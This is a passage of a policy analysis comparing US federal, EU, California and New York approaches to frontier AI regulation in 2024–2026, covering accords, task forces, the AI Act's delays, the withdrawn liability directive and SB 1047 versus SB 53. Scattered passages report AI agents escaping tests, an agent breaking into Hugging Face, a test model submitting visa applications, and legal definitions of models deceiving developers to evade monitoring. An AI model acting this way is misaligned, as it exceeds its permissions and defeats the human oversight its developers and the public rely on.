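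Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

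Biden's voluntary commitments also came before any binding duty, but his administration was already drafting its executive order when it announced the second group of commitments. The 2026 accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

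The accord asks for outside auditors, which makes it stricter than the unfinished reporting rule in that respect. But the auditors report to the company's board, while the rule would have sent test results to the government.

| Measure | Who it covers | Is it compulsory? | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Any company above the computing thresholds | It would have been | Quarterly notices, and answers about security and test results |
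| Executive order, June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | No | Up to 30 days of early access |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | One company | Yes | No regular information |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | No | No guaranteed reports |

On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed dates. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the audits unless the companies publish them.

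### A task force and two kinds of investigation

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that under its charter the group is to review how companies report breaches and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". Clayton said the group would also recommend what role the federal government should have.

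The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force asked the President's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The President had referred the question to the task force, which then referred part of it to another panel. But the deadline is short, and the task force's leaders run agencies that could carry out some of its advice.

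According to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael was to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Without a legal reporting deadline, companies cannot know when a notification counts as delayed, but the June letter gave them a reason to take the warning seriously.

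An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can use its existing powers against unfair or deceptive business practices, for example if a company misleads customers about its safeguards, but they do not give it general authority to set safety standards for frontier models. Ferguson now leads the FTC as well as part of the task force that is seeking the companies' cooperation.

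The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, write guidance for prosecutors and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated targets include foreign governments, criminal organisations and companies that break existing law.

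### Why officials prefer to act case by case

The administration's main argument is that general rules would slow American companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June order, credits the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump has also relied on the points about China and existing law enforcement made by opponents of the bills in Congress. Clayton argued that being first would leave the country better able to address AI's risks, particularly those from its adversaries.

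Acting on a single case is also faster than writing a general rule. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter, but the reporting rule was still unfinished four months after the bureau proposed it. A general rule can also cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, whereas an official with evidence about a particular model can deal with that model alone. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court let agencies develop policy through individual cases, although it preferred rules where possible.

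But because the letter is unpublished, other developers do not know which weakness the government considered unacceptable or how to correct it. Export law also exempts such decisions from notice and comment and from much of the usual court review. Just Security notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. A published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

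The objection that regulation is burdensome is also weaker against a reporting rule than against licensing or a power to block releases. The 2024 proposal would have taken some staff time at a few very large companies and would not have delayed a model. It might also have helped officials make better-informed decisions in individual cases. In June the government reportedly acted on a report about a jailbreak that Amazon had chosen to share. Quarterly reports might not have revealed that jailbreak, but officials would already have had Anthropic's own test results and the right to ask the company further questions.

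## The European Union: duties adopted, then delegated, postponed or withdrawn

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI that puts binding duties on frontier developers. In 2026 it postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, shortly before most of them were due to start. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models started on time, although outside experts had to fill in the details. A separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI never became law.

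The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. A proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text.

### The AI Act's timetable

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, marking exams, policing and border control, and safety components of products such as lifts. A general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" and carries extra duties if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposals. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as systemic risks.

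| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
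| High-risk uses listed in the act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponed duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, so they matter less to frontier developers than the rules on general-purpose models do.

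### Waiting for technical standards

The act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. It doesn't specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to measure its accuracy. Those details go into harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

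Companies can ignore these standards and prove another way that they comply. But if a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the Union's legal gazette, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* describes this "presumption of conformity". The presumption is valuable to a small company, which could otherwise spend a lot on lawyers and still not know whether it had done enough.

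According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, accepted the job in May 2023, more than a year before the act came into force. Their final report to the Commission was due by 30 April 2025, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), but they missed that deadline. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission formally revised the deadline and that work would continue into 2026.

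The size of the project helps explain the delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that over 1,000 experts across five working groups contributed, and that the standards are interdependent, so a dispute over one can delay others. Many of the experts had never written a standard before. They also had to agree by consensus and start work while legislators were still changing the law.

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that on 30 September the boards stopped accepting proposals unrelated to the AI Act. Two weeks later they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The law firm CMS explains that the package cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a small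 group to finish.

Several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus, and MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people opposed it. The members had a point, because a union with one expert on a committee has more say when everyone must agree than when a selected group writes the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

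Outsiders also had trouble following the work on standards. In November 2026, after a complaint about the process, the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot compel the Commission to act.

The Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers only quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for complying, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The announcement came eleven weeks after most high-risk duties were originally due to start.

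### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems.

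The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission had changed its position within four months. The companies had also asked it to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, but it left those dates unchanged.

The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Starting on time would therefore have cost companies much more than expected. The regulation also claims that its changes do not reduce protection.

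The lack of standards was real, as the date of the first one confirms, but the Commission was responsible for part of the problem. The act allowed it to write "common specifications" itself if standards did not arrive. It was also due to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* dates the consultation on a full draft to 19 May, after negotiators had already agreed to the delay. Some national governments had also failed to set up their authorities on time, and then voted in the Council for a postponement based partly on that failure.

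Civil society groups opposed the omnibus from the start. In November 2025 more than 100 of them, including trade unions, signed a letter against it and a parallel proposal on data protection. They feared the delay would leave people without safeguards for longer when AI helped decide whether they got a job or a public benefit, and they thought it rewarded those who had not prepared. The EU's data protection authorities also raised concerns in a joint opinion in January 2026.

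In the Parliament, some Social Democrats and Greens objected to reopening the act so soon. Most members accepted a delay but disliked the Commission's plan for setting it, under which the high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Members replaced this with fixed dates and adopted their position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

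With fixed dates, companies know when they have to be ready, and the Commission can't choose when the rules start to apply. But the standards may not exist by then, so the same argument for delay could be made again in 2027.

Negotiations between the Parliament and the Council failed in late April but succeeded on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says the law was published on 24 July "at the very last minute". It entered into force three days later, six days before most high-risk duties would have started.

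The omnibus also exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the law on machines by August 2028. The wiki attributes this change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. If that is correct, the change can be traced to a government protecting an important national industry, although it moved the safety requirements to another law rather than abolishing them.

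High-risk systems that reach the market during the sixteen-month delay may remain exempt for years after it ends. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must eventually comply.

The same regulation also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts that the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared there. The Parliament backed a ban in March, and the ban applied from 2 December. As in the US Congress, legislators moved quickly when the harm had visible victims. They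 also did not need to wait for a technical standard, because the regulation itself sets out what a provider must do.

### A code of practice for the most capable models

Since 2 August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are as general as those for high-risk systems, and the act left the details to a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply.

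The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The act required the code by 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began.

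Its chapter on safety asks developers to publish a summary of how they manage severe risks, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test it. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. US federal officials have set no comparable deadlines.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties, but must show the AI Office how it meets them.

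The Union also gave companies extra time under these rules. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them in the first year, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The omnibus later removed the Commission's power to approve a code and so give it general legal force. The regulation says this approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

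The delay to the code did less damage than the delay to the standards because the drafters of the code had only one document to finish. The act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was not ready by August 2025. The Commission had a comparable power for high-risk systems, but using it would have meant replacing a set of technical documents covering products and services in many industries.

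### The first year of enforcement powers

On 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's work.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

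The incident reports left officials with incomplete information. In late July Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had just sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

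On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined Anthropic or OpenAI. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual global sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

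Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Canada's amended bill would have had a similar gap. But the European act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of that risk assessment. If a court accepted that reading, the act would cover some accidents inside laboratories without new legislation.

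*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and asked for the means to check these declarations.

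### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In most European countries, someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. A rejected job applicant who suspects that an AI hiring system discriminated against her can rarely see how the system works, so she may be unable to prove either.

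The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some cases presume that the breach had caused the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. This was a fairly modest change to the burden of proof, since the claimant would still have had to prove the breach.

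The Parliament put the proposed directive aside while it negotiated the AI Act, and members disagreed when they returned to it. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative preparing an opinion for the internal market committee, called it premature and unnecessary in January 2025. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat leading the Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue. On 11 February the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to propose something else. Voss called the decision a strategic mistake. The Commission formally withdrew the directive later that year.

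Opponents could point to another law already in place, the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury or property damage from a defective AI product without proving fault. But the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and a company such as Hugging Face cannot use it to claim for a break-in.

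"No foreseeable agreement" was a prediction that may well have been correct, but neither the Parliament nor the Council had voted on the text. Only the Commission can normally propose EU laws, so the directive's supporters in the Parliament could not reintroduce it themselves, as a member of the US Congress could with a bill. They did know who had ended the directive and why, whereas British campaigners learned less about what happened to their missing frontier bill.

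### Why the outcomes differed

The availability of technical documents partly explains why the general-purpose duties took effect while the high-risk duties were postponed. Companies had a finished code when the general-purpose duties began, but no cited standards as the high-risk date approached. This does not explain the withdrawal of the liability directive, which mainly concerned how judges should treat evidence and needed no standards.

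The number of companies affected probably mattered as well. The high-risk rules reach manufacturers, banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities in every member state, many of them with good access to their own governments. The duties for systemic-risk models fall on a small group of developers, most of them American, with Mistral the main European exception. A delay to the high-risk rules therefore helped far more European businesses, and far more governments had reason to argue for it.

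American pressure explains the pattern less well. The United States objected to the code of practice in 2025, and President Trump accuses the Union of using its technology laws against American firms. Yet the rules that weigh most heavily on American AI developers kept their dates, while much of the relief went to European industry. The withdrawal of the liability proposal is more ambiguous. The Commission announced it on the day that Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* that the aim was to make Europe more competitive and denied acting under American pressure. The timing doesn't disprove this, particularly since the Commission work programme that contained the withdrawal would have taken more than a day to write.

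How easily a measure could be delayed or dropped also depended on whether it was already law. Once the AI Act was in force, its duties would begin unless the Parliament and the Council passed another law in time. Opponents of the high-risk rules got such a law passed with six days to spare, which required majorities in both institutions. The liability directive was still a proposal, so the Commission could withdraw it alone.

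The Commission has more freedom over enforcement than over the timetable. It can keep every date in the act and still avoid a confrontation with Washington by only requesting information. Its decision whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore be better evidence of American influence than the timetable.

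## California: a veto, an expert group and a narrower law

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier developers to guard against catastrophes, and asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. The group finished its work in under nine months. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the group's advice but left out several of the vetoed bill's duties.

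### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as large modifications of such models. A state agency would update the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

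The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed protections against its theft and a way to shut down training and every copy under the developer's control. The shutdown requirement would not have covered copies of an openly released model that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol with tests for critical harm and conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted version and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

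Before release, the developer would have to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

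If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, these maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop the violation. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's rules on thresholds and audits.

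### Amendments and lobbying

The first version was stricter in some ways. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes that version's "positive safety determination", a developer's reasonable belief that a model did not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. Few developers could confidently make that determination about a model they had not yet built.

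In August 2024 Wiener accepted further changes, including several that Anthropic had proposed. He dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state and replaced a planned regulatory division with the board. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the Attorney General could no longer seek the largest penalties before there was harm or an imminent threat. Someone who spent less than $10 million modifying another company's model would not take on the developer's duties.

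OpenAI, Google, Meta, technology investors and several California Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Developers of openly released models feared being held liable for how others used them. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's place as a global hub (CalChamber (2024)).

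Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, three advocacy groups behind the bill, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

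The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that because it relied on computing power and cost, it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous, and might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

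The bill therefore covered too little in one respect and too much in another. A threshold based on a model's actual risks could in principle fix both problems. But many of SB 1047's duties applied before training, when a developer can estimate the computing power required but can't yet measure the model's dangerous abilities.

Newsom rejected two other arguments against the bill, that there was no problem to solve and that a state had no role in national security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

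Company lobbying may have influenced Governor Newsom, since he shared the industry's worry that SB 1047 would hurt innovation. His main complaint, that the bill might miss dangerous small models, is harder to attribute to companies that wanted less regulation. Nobody has shown which concern led him to veto the bill.

Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's final Senate vote had reached that threshold, but its Assembly vote was six short of the 54 required. The rules printed by the California State Assembly (2024) gave legislators 60 days to consider a veto, not counting joint recesses. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending", so although the governor openly rejected the bill, the legislature never held a final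 vote on the veto.

### The expert group

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state. The group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

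Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 that August, so supporters of the bill had some reason to doubt the group's neutrality. But the experts who reviewed the group's draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took comments until 8 April and received more than 60. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025) notes that the draft already considered thresholds based on a model's capabilities or number of users. The final version, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared on 17 June. It took no position on any particular bill, but offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". Its more specific advice was to:

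- make developers publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing and the effects of their models;
- protect whistleblowers, and consider covering risks that break no law;
- give independent researchers a "safe harbor", so that companies could not ban or sue them for testing models in the public interest;
- require developers to report harmful incidents, and let users report them voluntarily;
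- avoid relying on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate.

The case for transparency relied partly on an index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed. Their average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto and even since their own draft. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The company said in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

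The group drew on history for evidence about regulation. Tobacco companies had research showing that smoking was harmful but publicly emphasised doubt, and weaker federal rules overrode some states' attempts to act. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet within a day, exploiting a kind of weakness that researchers had described years earlier. The group concluded that governments should act while a technology's design is still easy to change. It acknowledged that AI differs from seat belts and pesticides, which a state can regulate within its own borders.

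Comparisons like these suggest what can go wrong, but cannot show how well a particular AI rule would work. The group also produced little of the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. It mostly summarised existing research, and it reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Some of its newest evidence came from the companies' own tests.

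### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener tried again before the group had published its report. On 7 January 2025 he introduced SB 53 as a short statement of intent that mentioned the group's findings as a possible basis for the law (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)). He rewrote the bill in July, after the final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as an attempt to implement the report, "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

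The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted, published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Element | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Weakened |
| Updating the thresholds | A state agency changes them by regulation | The Department of Technology makes recommendations to legislators | Weakened |
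| Safety protocol | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developers publish and follow a framework of their own | Weakened |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Dropped |
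| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training cost, or 30% for a repeat violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Damages for safety violations | The Attorney General may seek them | Penalties only | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Approves rules and guidance | No equivalent | Dropped |
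| Customer checks at computing clusters | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Special protection for employees who work on serious risks | Weakened |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded | Kept |
| Public report on each new model | Not required | Required at or before release | Added |
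| Reports on risks from a company's internal use of its models | Not required | Sent to the state, normally every three months | Added |

SB 53's penalties are lower than SB 1047's, but they are easier to impose in one respect, because the Attorney General can penalise a large developer for not publishing its framework or for breaking it, even if nobody has been harmed. SB 1047 reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. But a company under SB 53 largely decides what its framework promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

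SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. It requires a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm, when loss of control causes death or injury, or when someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights and death or injury follows. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins of 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries, so most of them probably did not have to be reported.

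SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly than the new law does. A developer would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of its safety controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might well have qualified. But SB 1047 did not require the reports on internal use that the new law does, which must cover the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

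Legislators passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Both houses gave the narrower bill slightly fewer votes in favour than they had given SB 1047, but this time the governor signed it, on 29 September 2025. Anthropic also endorsed it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

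### Audits return

Compulsory audits first reappeared in Illinois, where SB 315, of July 2026, requires them from 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have. A developer could use one audit wherever it does business, so the Illinois rule could affect how companies work in California. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law.

In September 2026 California returned to the subject with SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would have given companies a reason to cooperate without a mandate, but it might also have made it harder for people injured by a certified model to win compensation.

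The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require the auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and reporting. Neither bill, in those versions, required frontier developers to be audited. But rules for auditors would make compulsory audits more useful, because a company that hires its own auditor has an interest in choosing a lenient one.

### New York without an expert group

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the same month the California report came out. The bill would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Earlier drafts had also required annual audits.

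Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with legislators instead of vetoing the bill or asking experts for advice. She signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that they would pass the amendments. These removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and aligned most of the text with SB 53. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

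New York's bill also lost its ban on unsafe releases and most of its financial penalties, so a bill can lose such provisions without an expert referral. The comparison is imperfect because Hochul could use SB 53 as a model. Still, both governors wanted to keep AI companies in their states and avoid rules that differed too much from those elsewhere. These shared aims may explain the similar results better than anything the California group wrote.

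### Did the referral improve the law?

SB 53's supporters can point out that California now has a law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents it as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. Several of the law's provisions, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, closely follow the expert group's report. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider two tests from the report, which are how early a company can know whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can check. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had backed SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, according to a Senate analysis (California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025)).

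The referral also caused little delay. SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied only to violations from January 2026 onward, and SB 53 took effect that month. The quick response fits Tama's finding that panels appointed by the executive have more influence than those appointed by legislators. Newsom had asked for the advice himself, and any new bill needed his approval.

Most of the evidence for the less favourable reading comes from the report. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential" and warned that transparency alone was insufficient, yet SB 53 contains neither compulsory audits nor the safe harbour for researchers. They preferred evaluators with no commercial ties to the developer, so they might have found SB 1047's audits too weak, but that would have been a reason to improve the audits rather than remove them.

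The law also kept the computing threshold that Newsom had given as his main reason for the veto. It replaced the cost threshold with one based on revenue, although the report had advised against general measures of company size because small companies can build influential models. The law still doesn't cover dangerous small models, which were the veto message's central example. If the threshold had been the decisive problem in 2024, Newsom should have objected to it again in 2025.

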